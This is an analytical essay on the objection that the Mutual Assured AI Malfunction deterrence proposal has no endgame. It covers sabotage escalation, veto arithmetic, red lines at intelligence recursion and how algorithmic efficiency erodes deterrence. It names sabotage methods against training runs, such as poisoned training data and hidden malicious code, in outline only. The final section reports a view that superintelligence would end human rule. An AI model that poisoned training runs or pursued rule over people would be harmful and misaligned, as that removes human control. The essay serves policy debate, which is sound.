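# The objection that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) has no endgame

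## What was proposed in March 2025, and how the standoff was meant to end

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a theory of how great powers will behave, and ought to behave, as artificial intelligence becomes strong enough to upset the balance of power. It holds that a state that bids for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and that states that understand this will hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed the theory in March 2025 in the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an AI risk nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. Critics soon objected that the standoff has no endgame, because it either blocks a beneficial superintelligence indefinitely or only postpones the race. Hendrycks has since defended the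 scheme, notably in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, September 2025), which answered its critics.

The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither nuclear power dared to strike first because the other would keep enough weapons to destroy it in return (a "second-strike capability"). The two are only loosely alike. Nuclear deterrence can last as long as the arsenals do because it restrains the use of weapons that both sides already have, whereas MAIM restrains the building of something that does not yet exist and from which its proponents expect great benefits. Readers of the proposal will therefore ask how the standoff is meant to end, a question that readers of nuclear strategy seldom had to ask.

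### Why a rival's superintelligence is a threat

Hendrycks and colleagues use "superintelligence" to mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including weapons research and AI research. A state that built such a system and kept control of it might gain a strategic monopoly, that is, complete dominance over every other state, including nuclear powers. Nuclear weapons would not reliably protect the other states. In a podcast interview with Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, Hendrycks said that AI might, for example, make the oceans transparent, so that submarines could no longer hide, or design a missile defence good enough to blunt an adversary's retaliation (transcript in Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja (2025), *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*). If the state lost control, the system would endanger everyone, including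 the state that built it.

So the rival has reason to intervene whether or not a superintelligence can be controlled, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* explained when it summarised the paper. This strengthens the argument, because governments disagree, and will keep disagreeing, about whether anyone can control a superintelligence, and a frightened rival can act without settling the question. TIME's op-ed *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which presented the paper to a general American readership, reversed the roles. It argued that if Beijing came close to superintelligence first, the United States would face an existential threat whether or not Beijing could control what it was building, and might rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres.

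Hendrycks and colleagues place the moment of greatest danger before any superintelligence exists, during what they call an intelligence recursion: fully autonomous AI research, in which a population of AIs designs the next generation, as distinct from research that AI only assists. They ask the reader to imagine one AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human, and then 10,000 copies of it working around the clock. Together, the copies would supply the raw labour of a million researchers, while Hendrycks guessed in the Lawfare interview that OpenAI then had about 200. Experiments take time and chips are scarce, which would limit the gain, but even a tenfold overall speedup would put a decade of progress into a single year.

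A recursion is thus the natural red line, a development that a state says or implies would provoke sabotage. The line is not sharp, because, as Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the automation of research is gradual, and a leading state could advance in steps too small for any one of them to trigger a response. Delaney answers that a threat can deter without a precise trigger, much as Russian pilots can be deterred without knowing exactly what would make a NATO country shoot.

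Hendrycks and colleagues judge acceptable risk in such a venture by the threshold associated with the physicist Arthur Compton, who had to consider during the Manhattan Project whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Compton would have called off the work if the chance had been above about three in a million. This exacting standard matters again in their account of how the standoff might end.

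### How sabotage would work

Deterrence requires that rivals can carry out their threats, and *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that they can. A serious attempt at superintelligence needs enormous data centres, which satellites can see and missiles can reach. It needs electricity and cooling, and an attacker can disable either without touching the chips. It also needs people. Hendrycks argued in the Lawfare interview that a single unknown flaw in Slack, the messaging service, would let Chinese intelligence see most of what goes on inside the leading American laboratories. He added that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of top researchers there, and that the Chinese state could pressure them through their families at home.

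Hendrycks argues against trying to make the laboratories secure enough to keep out a superpower. Such security would take many years to build, and the companies would lose much of their workforce. He also expects it to reduce stability, because a rival that cannot see into a project will assume the worst. He cites the Open Skies Treaty, under which states allowed one another's surveillance flights for the sake of stability. Hendrycks and colleagues judge that burying data centres would be slow and very expensive, and that a saboteur could strike during construction. MAIM depends on projects remaining vulnerable. If states succeeded in hardening their projects, that is, protecting them so that rivals could no longer sabotage them, the deterrent would disappear.

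The paper calls any such act of sabotage a maiming attack and arranges the possibilities on an escalation ladder that rivals are supposed to understand in advance. The lowest rung is espionage to learn what a rival is building. The next is covert interference, in which an insider corrupts the training data or hackers quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. This is followed by overt cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally broader hostilities that extend beyond AI. The paper predicts that states will seldom need the upper rungs. Hendrycks called physical strikes "pretty needless", given how much a cyberattack can do.

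### The strategies MAIM was to replace

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as the deterrent part of a larger strategy that also includes keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and using AI to strengthen the economy and armed forces. They arrive at it by rejecting three alternatives.

One option is to put no restrictions on AI developers, their models or the sale of chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that this is not a security strategy, because it would give dangerous capabilities to adversaries and terrorists.

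Another is a voluntary moratorium, in which the powers agree to stop when their systems reach some hazardous level of ability. The authors reply that militaries want many of those same abilities, and that without verification (ways for states to check that a rival's projects keep to agreed limits), each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on with its own. In their view, a moratorium lacks a threat to enforce it. This is an objection to relying on promises to pause more than to pausing itself. A MAIM regime that worked would itself be a pause on superintelligence, enforced by fear of sabotage, so a critic who asks how a moratorium would end can ask the same of MAIM.

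The remaining option, which had the most support in Washington at the time, was a national project modelled on the Manhattan Project, meant to reach superintelligence first and secure a strategic monopoly. "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that rivals would not let such a project proceed unopposed. "You can't do a Manhattan Project secretly in today's day and age," Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues. He said people would notice a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert and several hundred missing researchers. The plan also presupposes a substantial lead over China, and by early 2025 he no longer thought the United States could count on one.

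### Forecast and advice

Much of the argument over MAIM has confused two claims, which Delaney calls "descriptive" and "normative" MAIM. Delaney notes that the original paper defends both. Descriptive MAIM is the prediction that states will sabotage, or credibly threaten to sabotage, a rival's attempt at superintelligence. Normative MAIM is the recommendation that states make this standoff more stable, because it is the safest option available.

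Delaney breaks the forecast into three premises, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and gives personal estimates of their probabilities. The first is that China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent). The second is that, given the first, China attacks American projects effectively enough to delay them by at least six months (60 percent). The third is that, given the first two, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60 percent). Multiplying these gives the whole forecast a probability of roughly 25 percent, even though Delaney considers each step more likely than not.

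In the questions and answers attached to the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues insist that they describe maiming attacks and do not advocate them. Hendrycks similarly told Frazier and colleagues that he was describing where the world might be later, once decision-makers took AI more seriously, and did not claim that Beijing already thought in these terms. The op-ed in TIME is less reserved. It states that the United States "must make clear" that a rival's destabilising project will provoke retaliation, and that the country should expand its capacity for cyberattack and its surveillance of foreign AI programmes. Advising a state to threaten retaliation is a recommendation even if, like nuclear strategists, one hopes the threat is never carried out. The paper's advice to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack on a power plant does not also black out a population, is a recommendation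 too.

The distinction between forecast and advice matters because the objection that MAIM has no endgame bears only on the advice. A forecast that states will sabotage one another can be correct even if the sabotage leads to nothing good. But anyone who urges governments to make a standoff more durable should explain what it is for and when it should stop.

### What the authors wrote about the ending

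That account is brief. In the paper Hendrycks and colleagues touch on the ending in four places.

*Superintelligence Strategy* says the net effect of the threat of sabotage "may be a stalemate that postpones" superintelligence, while also preventing many ways of losing control and frustrating attempts at monopoly. "Postpones" implies that superintelligence comes eventually, whereas a "stalemate" is a position from which neither player can move. The paper does not reconcile the two here, and each half of the later objection relies on one of these words.

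"Superintelligence Strategy" ends its advice on keeping the regime stable by saying that the regime is not meant to last for decades. This sets a rough limit on the wait but doesn't name an event that would end it.

The fullest statement of how the standoff would end is a single sentence in the Conclusion. During a period of détente, an easing of tension among the powers, a "slow, multilaterally supervised intelligence recursion" could go ahead and produce a superintelligence, with a low tolerance for risk and negotiated sharing of the benefits. The hope is that prosperity would bring détente, because states enriched by ordinary AI would see more to gain from trade and less from confrontation. This is an endgame of a sort, in which several states together supervise the same process that would justify sabotage if one state attempted it alone. But the sentence does not explain how rivals who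 have been spying on and threatening each other's laboratories would come to run one together.

The fourth passage, the fifth of the attached questions and answers, makes the same point on safety grounds: people should attempt a recursion only under controlled conditions, if at all. In their chapter on keeping AI out of dangerous hands and under control, the authors call a recursion "currently ill-advised" and discuss safeguards for conducting one. These safeguards leave open which governments would have to be satisfied before a recursion began.

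In a Lawfare interview two weeks after the paper came out, Hendrycks added only a little detail. He predicted that states would forestall superintelligence unless someone pursued it "under more agreeable conditions", by which he meant clear benefit-sharing "or something more multilateral". That would be "much later on". He gave no date, but together with the paper's remark about decades, this suggests a wait of some years, perhaps ten or more. Meanwhile, states would keep competing in robotics, chip-making and drones. Neither the TIME op-ed nor the Center for AI Safety newsletter mentions ending the standoff with a supervised recursion, so a critic who had read only these popular presentations could fairly suppose that Hendrycks and his co-authors had never thought of it.

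*Superintelligence Strategy* still leaves serious gaps. It does not say who decides that conditions are right. Under the logic of deterrence, a project survives only if every rival able to sabotage it chooses not to, which suggests that each capable state holds a veto. That would include Russia, which, as the op-ed notes, has little chance of reaching superintelligence first and so perhaps has the least reason to let anyone else try. It is unclear whether the proposal is meant to allow such a veto, or how many states "multilaterally" is meant to include.

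They also give no test, and the Conclusion puts no number on "low risk tolerance". If it means Compton's three in a million, the bar is very high. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he put the chance of things ending in catastrophe, or extremely poorly for everyone, at about 50-50, down from 80 percent some years before. That estimate covers the whole course of AI development rather than a careful joint project, so the two figures measure different things, but they are more than a hundred-thousandfold apart. Nobody has a method that could certify a risk as small as Compton's for an unprecedented technology. If the powers may accept a higher risk, the paper offers no way to choose the figure, although an appendix lists "omnicide risk-tolerance", the chance of killing everyone that an actor will accept, as a metric.

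A final question is who would control the superintelligence once it existed. A state could receive its full share of the benefits, such as new medicines and cheap energy, and still be at the mercy of whoever controlled the system, which is the danger that the argument for MAIM starts from. Delaney reads the normative proposal as having the United States and China advance slowly together "under the continued threat of MAIMing actions", so that the possibility of sabotage keeps both honest during the joint project. That is a sensible reading, but the threat protects them only while sabotage still works, and a finished superintelligence might well be able to defend itself.

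## The objection of spring 2025 that superintelligence would be blocked indefinitely

The objection that MAIM has no endgame is a dilemma. Set out in full, it runs:

1. While the standoff holds, no state may attempt an intelligence recursion.
2. The standoff will hold either for good or for a time.
3. If it holds for good, the world never receives the benefits of superintelligence.
4. If it holds for a time, the race resumes afterwards among the same rivals.
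5. Either way, the standoff leads nowhere good.

No text from 2025 appears to make the whole argument. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) comes close. It describes a regime in which threats of sabotage keep AI capabilities low, names MAIM as one version, and expresses considerable uncertainty about how stable the regime would be. A reader could construct the dilemma from those remarks, but the paper counts low capabilities as a protection. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise concludes that under MAIM "no one builds superintelligent AI", and presents this as an advantage over racing, because mutual deterrence slows both sides down. Whether this outcome counts for or against MAIM depends on what one expects superintelligence to bring.

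Premise 2 is hard to dispute, but premise 1 is too strong. Hendrycks and his co-authors would allow a supervised recursion that the rivals had agreed to, so the standoff rules out only a recursion without consent. The benefits are lost for good only if consent never comes. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM will hold off destabilising projects "for some years", until states can move to a more stable arrangement. But MAIM may still lack a procedure for ending, even if nobody intends it to be permanent.

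### The arithmetic of a veto

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a project can expect sabotage if even one rival finds it too risky, even if the others accept it. Suppose that five states are able to sabotage a joint project, and that each independently has a 20 percent chance of objecting. The chance that all five consent is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent, so the project would probably not go ahead even though each state would probably accept it. With three states the chance of unanimous consent is 51 percent, and with ten it is 11 percent.

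Bargaining could change these figures a lot. If promises of shared benefits cut each state's chance of objecting to 5 percent, all five would consent about 77 percent of the time. If the promises win over only four states and leave the fifth with a 60 percent chance of objecting, the figure falls to 33 percent. The outcome then depends mostly on the most reluctant state, which can hold out for a larger share once it understands this. Shared benefits also do not answer every objection. They may satisfy a government that fears being left behind, but only better evidence of safety would persuade a government that thinks the project might kill everyone.

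The assumption that the states decide independently is also too pessimistic, because their governments would read much of the same technical evidence. If they always objected or consented together, the chance of consent would be 80 percent. The actual chance is presumably between the two figures.

Consent would also have to last. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most projections suggest that a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, and a rival could change its mind at any point. If the five governments each made a new decision at each of four reviews, the chance that all of them would consent every time would be about 1 percent. Governments are more consistent than this calculation assumes, but a project that outlasts an election or a change of leader needs the successor's consent too.

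A state that objects to a project may not sabotage it. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the victim might deter the saboteur. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. If only half of the objecting states in the example acted, the project would survive 59 percent of the time. This reluctance does little to help defenders of MAIM, because it makes superintelligence easier to build only by weakening the deterrent.

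### Would rivals ever consent?

Hendrycks announced the paper on LessWrong, a forum where many readers worry about AI risk, in the post *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence). One commenter doubted that MAIM would deter countries, because the first to build a sufficiently advanced AI could strike before anyone could retaliate. Julian Bradshaw replied that MAIM is supposed to operate before that point. On Bradshaw's reading, neither China nor the United States could build superintelligence "without at least implicit consent from the other", because both would have agreed to measures that keep their projects easy to sabotage. Neither would consent without strong guarantees that the system would not be used for a first strike or kill everyone.

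This makes the veto the scheme's main safeguard, since a project that every rival had examined and approved would be safer than one approved only by its owner. Bradshaw conceded, however, that the guarantees would be harder to give than in the nuclear case, where a state can show that a reactor is civilian. The peaceful and military uses of superintelligence are much harder to separate.

Ben Livengood argued that if the two powers could convince each other that an AI they were building together could not harm either of them, they would already be far closer to eliminating the risk of catastrophe than anyone is now. In other words, they would have nearly solved alignment, the problem of making an AI's aims and behaviour what people intend. Livengood also thought that governments with very different estimates of the danger would hardly cooperate, while those with similar estimates would either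 join in preventing the technology or build roughly the same thing together.

Livengood's argument shows that consent would have to wait for a technical solution to alignment, not that consent is impossible. It may understate the difficulty of getting consent. An AI that faithfully obeyed its operators would count as aligned on one common understanding of the word, but a partner without access to the controls should fear exactly that kind of AI. The partners would therefore also need to agree on who gives the orders. MAIM does not forbid alignment research, so a long standoff could give researchers time to produce the evidence on which consent depends, provided that somebody pays for the work and its results persuade foreign governments.

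A commenter called mikko expected the powers to reach agreement sooner. If one nation seemed to be reaching for a strategic monopoly, its allies and enemies would have similar reasons to demand assurances, and they would try negotiation before force. The commenter thought this pressure would lead to superintelligence being developed "as an international effort" under close monitoring. Mikko's model was the Cuban missile crisis, which ended when Kennedy accepted a trade he thought any rational person would call fair. Another reader asked whether this meant American inspectors at the Chinese company DeepSeek and Chinese inspectors at OpenAI. In reply, mikko cited START I, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which provided for about twelve types of inspection.

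These precedents support part of the forecast, because they show that enemies can inspect each other's facilities and trade concessions under pressure. But the Cuban bargain removed missiles, and START I reduced arsenals that each side already owned and continued to control separately. Neither required the two powers to build a decisive weapon together. mikko acknowledged that the forecast might look optimistic and that international cooperation on security had a mixed record.

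### The comparison with a moratorium

If the standoff can end only by agreement, one may wonder why the powers should not start with one. In a LessWrong post, the user mr beastly asked why Hendrycks and his co-authors dismissed a moratorium as "aspirational, but not a viable plan" while recommending a regime of espionage, blackmail and possible strikes on data centres. The user likened MAIM to a hot war and a negotiated moratorium to a cold one. Hendrycks and his co-authors had cited Compton's threshold of three in a million, and mr beastly asked why they did not call for a pause whenever experts put the risk of extinction above it. The user argued that the time for a pause had already come, since many AI researchers gave estimates of 5 to 20 percent.

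The label "hot war" is unfair to the proposal, since deterrence succeeds when nobody carries out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer the main question much as the original paper did, by arguing that the threat of sabotage supplies the enforcement that a promise alone lacks. That is a good reason to combine a moratorium with a threat, but not to prefer the threat alone. A treaty can also include an expiry date, scheduled reviews, and a rule for deciding when work may resume, whereas a deterrent has none of these unless the parties negotiate them. Until they do, a state that wants to begin a recursion can learn whether its rivals consent only by asking them or by starting and seeing how they respond.

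### The loss of a chance at dominance

Wildeford and Delaney write that MAIM would mean locking in the current balance of power and giving up the opportunity to use AI to make the world order more liberal and democratic. They add that the United States might not want to give up a possible bid for dominance. They make this objection briefly, in an article mostly about their doubts that states will behave as MAIM predicts. It differs from the claim that MAIM would deprive humanity of medicines or cheap energy.

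It still exposes a difficulty that the promise of shared benefits cannot remove. A jointly supervised superintelligence might deliver everything that, according to premise 3, the world would lose. But MAIM is meant to preserve some balance of power, and rivals would consent to the project only if it left them secure, so it would not give the United States the kind of dominance that Wildeford and Delaney have in mind. An American who values the chance to remake the world order will therefore see the supervised ending as a loss, even though that limit on American power may be a Chinese official's main reason to agree.

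"Locking in" is perhaps too strong a phrase. MAIM is meant to prevent a sudden and complete break in the balance of power. States could still compete in other fields, and ordinary economic growth could shift the balance a long way over time.

### Where permitted AI ends

The most direct reply to the charge of lost benefits is that MAIM forbids only recursion, so companies could keep selling models and scientists could keep using them. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, someone writing as one of the paper's authors argues that the line between recursion and other AI work is workable because a recursion would probably take months, and rivals could detect and disrupt it.

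Another commenter there defends the line by its effect on the gap between states. The danger to a country depends on how far ahead its rival is, and a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous difference in capability. If the United States and China could be confident of staying close together throughout, each would have less reason to sabotage the other. This narrows the prohibition considerably, because the fear of domination gives states much less reason to block a superintelligence they reach side by side than one that a single state reaches far ahead of the rest. The argument does not address the fear that nobody could control the result.

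How much AI development the reply would leave unblocked depends on where the line falls between AI that assists research and AI that conducts it autonomously. By late 2026 the leading laboratories were gradually approaching that line, with AI writing most of their code and doing a growing share of their research. Hendrycks and Khoja had quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on AI systems that help to make smarter ones and so turn a temporary lead into a durable advantage, and Sam Altman of OpenAI on how different progress would be if a decade's research took a year or a month. They took such statements to show that most frontier companies were planning for a recursion. Neither statement specifies when AI's role in research would become autonomous.

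A simple model shows why the moment when AI research becomes fully autonomous matters less than it seems to. Suppose that AI completes its share of the research almost instantly, while people do the rest at their old pace. If AI does half of the work, research goes twice as fast. At 90 percent it goes ten times as fast, and at 99 percent a hundred times. A laboratory could thus make a decade of progress in a year while its staff still did a tenth of the work. This would not meet the paper's definition of a recursion, because the research would not be fully autonomous. The model lends that definition some support, since the steepest gains come as the last human tasks disappear, but a rival that waited for full autonomy before acting would be too late.

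*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives a checklist for judging red lines. The checklist requires, among other things, that nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the line and that the deterring state can monitor the line. A red line at recursion does badly on the first condition if nearly autonomous research is enough to produce superintelligence. It is also hard to monitor, because satellite images can show a data centre but not whether people or AIs are choosing the experiments inside. One commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* argued that only human intelligence sources could reveal research that had crossed the line. Spies may well be able to find this out, given how poor security is at most laboratories, but they would have to detect a change in the division of labour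 that even the staff might find hard to date.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply, much as Delaney does, that a line need not be exact. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and no rival has tested where that threshold lies. This is a fair defence of vague threats as deterrents, but vagueness also increases the loss of benefits, because a cautious government that does not know where the line is will hold back some research that its rivals would have tolerated.

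The same problem arises if states choose an earlier line. David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, had argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja think this unlikely, but add that transparency measures could help states commit to earlier red lines with wider margins of safety. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that limits on AI infrastructure could make the standoff more stable by lengthening the time a state would need to break out. But the chips that could run a recursion can also run medical research and commercial software, so each additional margin of safety restricts some of the AI that, according to the reply, MAIM would leave alone. MAIM need not stop beneficial AI in general, but the version that does the most to prevent superintelligence also restricts other uses the most.

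### Possession and use

Nuclear deterrence avoids this difficulty because countries can keep the weapons they have built. Wildeford and Delaney note an exception for countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognise as nuclear-weapon states. For those countries, building a weapon is itself the red line, though it is a relatively clear and visible one.

MAIM applies the rule for outsiders to every state, including the great powers. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme, and distinguish such pre-emption from the retaliation that nuclear deterrence threatens. The comparison is apt, and it makes the question of how MAIM ends more pressing, because the United States does not pre-empt Iran's programme to prepare for a day when Iran may safely have a bomb. The Soviet Union did acquire the bomb, and the superpowers' rivalry could then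 settle into one where both had the weapon and neither used it. MAIM is meant to act before any state has a superintelligence, so rivals could not reach a similar settlement unless they first let each other build superintelligence.

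## The objection that sabotage only postpones the race

The standoff may hold only for a time. A state that loses a training run or a data centre still has its researchers, money and reasons for wanting superintelligence, so it can repair the damage and try again. Critics of MAIM made versions of this argument throughout 2025, usually as one doubt among several, and defenders concede more of it in their replies than one might expect.

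### How much time an attack would cost

In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, Vladimir Nesov doubted that cyberattacks could disable anything reliably, or for more than a few days or weeks. Several partly independent companies run dozens of large data centre campuses, so an attacker who shut down one would leave many others working. Nesov accepted that AI might invent stronger attacks, but expected AI-built defences to catch up soon. When another reader replied that a Chinese government facing permanent defeat would hardly limit itself to cyberattacks, Nesov agreed that the paper lists other methods and objected only to its use of cyberattacks as the central example.

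In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a blog review of the paper, Zvi Mowshowitz was not confident that sabotage would cause a delay of even a few months. He assumed that developers keep backups, saw no obvious way for a limited attack to stop a large training run indefinitely, and found it unclear "what a few months of sabotage buys you even if it works". Wildeford and Delaney add that a victim can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move the training to another one.

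The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models can carry out entire cyberattacks unaided on simulated networks. But these networks have no active defenders, and breaking into one does not show how long a real victim would stay disabled.

Longer delays seem to require harsher methods. Hendrycks and Khoja think that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years because the supply chains are fragile. Delaney mentions a nuclear detonation high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck power grids and electronics across a continent and might set AI back by years. This is the most extreme option on Delaney's list, and a government that used it would risk nuclear war.

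Short delays can add up, however. If an attacker could halt a project for two weeks in every eight, the project would lose a quarter of its working time, and three years of work would take four. The attacker would have to keep finding new ways in, since the victim would presumably close each one after discovering it.

Sabotage can also do harm that outlasts the repairs. Delaney points out that China could insert hidden malicious code into an American training run, or announce that it had. The United States might be unable to trust its own model for military work. A false announcement would be especially awkward, because engineers could never be sure they had searched hard enough for a flaw that did not exist.

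Delaying a rival by even a few months might help the saboteur a good deal. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States. A six-month setback to the leading American project would therefore erase the lead, and with it much of China's reason to fear a strategic monopoly. But the race would continue. If the United States sabotaged China's leading project in return, both countries would be set back and the United States would be ahead again.

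### Whether a state would stop at all

The threat of a delay will not deter a state that would lose as much by holding back. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the policy research organisation RAND, argue that a state that halts its own AI development ends up essentially as badly off as one that suffers a maiming attack, because either way it loses the programme. They add that racing at least offers some chance of success. David Abecassis similarly argued that an attack would not do a determined rival enough harm to deter it.

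Let *W* be the value a state places on winning, *s* the chance that sabotage stops it, and *C* the amount by which suffering an attack is worse than stopping voluntarily. The state gains by racing whenever (1 − *s*)*W* exceeds *sC*. If Rehman and colleagues are right, *C* is close to zero, so even a small chance of winning makes racing worthwhile. Deterrence requires *C* to exceed a ninth of *W* if sabotage works nine times in ten, and to exceed *W* if it works half the time.

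*C* is probably well above zero. MAIM forbids a recursion but leaves most other AI alone, so a state that holds back keeps the data centres and customers it might lose by provoking an attack. MIRI notes that the escalation ladder ends in broader hostilities, which would threaten assets beyond AI. A state that stops may also get concessions from its rival. Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to sabotage American projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own in exchange for an American slowdown.

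Still, a government that expects superintelligence to bring dominance over every other state will put *W* very high, and a ninth of it would be an enormous penalty. The saboteur could threaten a loss that large only from the upper rungs of the ladder, where it would itself risk war. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later essay restating the RAND critique, Mazarr doubts that either power could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Mazarr also sees a reason to hurry, because a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could block the attack.

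Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race at any cost. Its rivals would intervene gradually, showing at each step that they were willing to go further. By reserving their gravest threats for the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, they would give the racing state a reason to choose safer ones. That state would also have to spend heavily on hardening, leaving less for research. If it refused to negotiate or open its projects to scrutiny as well, its rivals would have ample evidence of its intentions and could "justifiably consider sober next steps".

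Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe that a state expecting this response would race at all costs. But their reply defends MAIM as a way to slow and expose a rival, and sabotage could do both while only postponing the race. They also do not specify the "sober next steps". Evidence of a rival's intentions is useful only if a government can still act on it, and a government that had run out of effective sabotage would have to choose between a wider conflict and a race of its own.

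### Why the leverage may run out

Sabotage is easiest when a project needs a vast and conspicuous collection of chips, and that need shrinks as algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical method to put models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale of capability. It estimates from this scale that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

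At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 16,700 next year and about 2,800 the year after (100,000 ÷ 6²) to reach the same capability. If each chip, with its share of the cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts, the project's power demand would fall from 150 megawatts to about 4 in two years. An analyst with satellite images would almost certainly spot the larger site, but would have trouble telling the smaller one from an ordinary commercial data centre.

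A slower trend produces the same result a little later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an earlier estimate of about threefold a year, at which the project would need some 11,000 chips after two years. It adds that the computing power a dollar buys grows by about 1.3 times a year. Inspectors who want to detect training at a given level of capability must therefore watch more and more of the world's chips, or watch a great many from the start.

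A reader of Delaney's review calculated that if training costs fall threefold a year, a run that costs a billion dollars now would cost about $4 million in five years. (If costs fall sixfold a year, it would take about three years.) Once a state could train a model capable of a recursion at a secret site, its rival might not learn of the project until the training was under way or finished. The reader expected that the rival would then give up on sabotage and accelerate its own work. On this view, MAIM delays superintelligence by "at most a few years", after which the race resumes in secret and under greater pressure.

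These projections are uncertain because nobody knows how many chips a superintelligence would need. If the first one needs ten million, the leverage will last longer. The efficiency figures are also for training a model to a given level, while a recursion would need chips to run thousands of copies and their experiments. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed to run models, but not necessarily at the same rate.

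Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that advances in algorithms and hardware do not depend on gathering huge numbers of chips in particular places. Sabotaging large data centres could therefore slow AI but could hardly halt it permanently, and eventually nobody would need such data centres to push beyond today's frontier. But if researchers need large data centres to find better algorithms, attacks on those data centres would slow the trend that makes sabotage less effective. A state would still have its existing algorithms, though, and could use them at smaller sites.

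Better protection could remove the leverage that the threat of sabotage provides, even if projects stayed large. Mowshowitz expects human saboteurs to achieve less as AIs do more of the work and error-checking, and expects cyberattacks to become harder once developers defend themselves seriously. A laboratory staffed mainly by AIs would also have fewer people for a foreign intelligence service to recruit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly suggest that a well-funded project could use many AIs to fix flaws in its software. They note that severe and well-aimed cyberattacks have been rare even in wars between states with strong cyber forces, so attackers may have little advantage to lose.

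If covert sabotage and cyberattacks both stopped working, deterrence would depend on threats to fire missiles at data centres. *Against racing to AGI* calls this "a dangerously unstable situation" and gives an example of how it could go wrong. One state begins to hide its most advanced work, so its rival comes to suspect, wrongly, that a particular data centre is training the most powerful system yet. The rival considers destroying the site to keep its threat believable, which would risk a nuclear exchange. Cheaper training would make such mistakes more likely, because there would be many more sites to suspect.

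### Holding the standoff for "some years"

Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM needs to last only until states can verify a more stable form of deterrence. A standoff that ended after five years would not have failed by their standard if that more stable form were ready to replace it. They expect the pressure of deterrence to push rivals towards such an arrangement.

This is a good answer to anyone who faults MAIM merely for being impermanent, but it requires the leverage to last until the replacement is ready. Suppose that rivals can find and disable any project with more than 10,000 chips but miss smaller ones, and that superintelligence would take 100,000 chips with today's algorithms. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a project could become small enough to miss in about 15 months. At threefold, it would take about 25 months. If superintelligence would take a million chips today, it would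 take roughly two and a half years at the faster rate and a little over four at the slower one. "Some years" may therefore be realistic, but only if the technical requirements are high or intelligence services are good at finding small projects.

A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article proposes extending the period deliberately. The commenter accepts that AI may come to need less centralised computing and that states may harden their projects, but argues that states should preserve their mutual vulnerability. They could agree to keep their chips concentrated even when they no longer had to, to disclose the amount, location and use of their computing power, and to leave their data centres unhardened. A state could enforce some of this alone, for instance by threatening to sabotage a large underground data centre while its rival was still building it. Other measures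 would need both sides' consent.

The proposal deals better with hardening than with efficiency. Each government can see whether the other is putting its data centres underground. But keeping the known chips together does little good if a few thousand undeclared ones are enough for a recursion, so the disclosures would have to cover small holdings too. A data centre left vulnerable to a rival is also vulnerable to criminals and to states outside the agreement. The commenter admits that a state would have several attractive ways to escape MAIM, including dispersing its chips, concealing its progress and threatening all-out retaliation for any sabotage.

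### Whether the delay is worth having

One LessWrong commenter accepted much of the paper's strategic reasoning but thought it described only the "penultimate stage" of the AI race. In the commenter's view, superintelligence would end human rule whoever built it, so the eventual winner would be an AI rather than China or the United States. Mitchell Porter, who makes the same case elsewhere on the forum, argues that keeping humans nominally in charge would not change this, because AIs would do almost all of the thinking behind each decision. Porter does not conclude that everyone will die, and tries to work out what values an AI should have if it is going to rule. If this view is right, delaying the race is useful mainly because it gives people more time to work on alignment.

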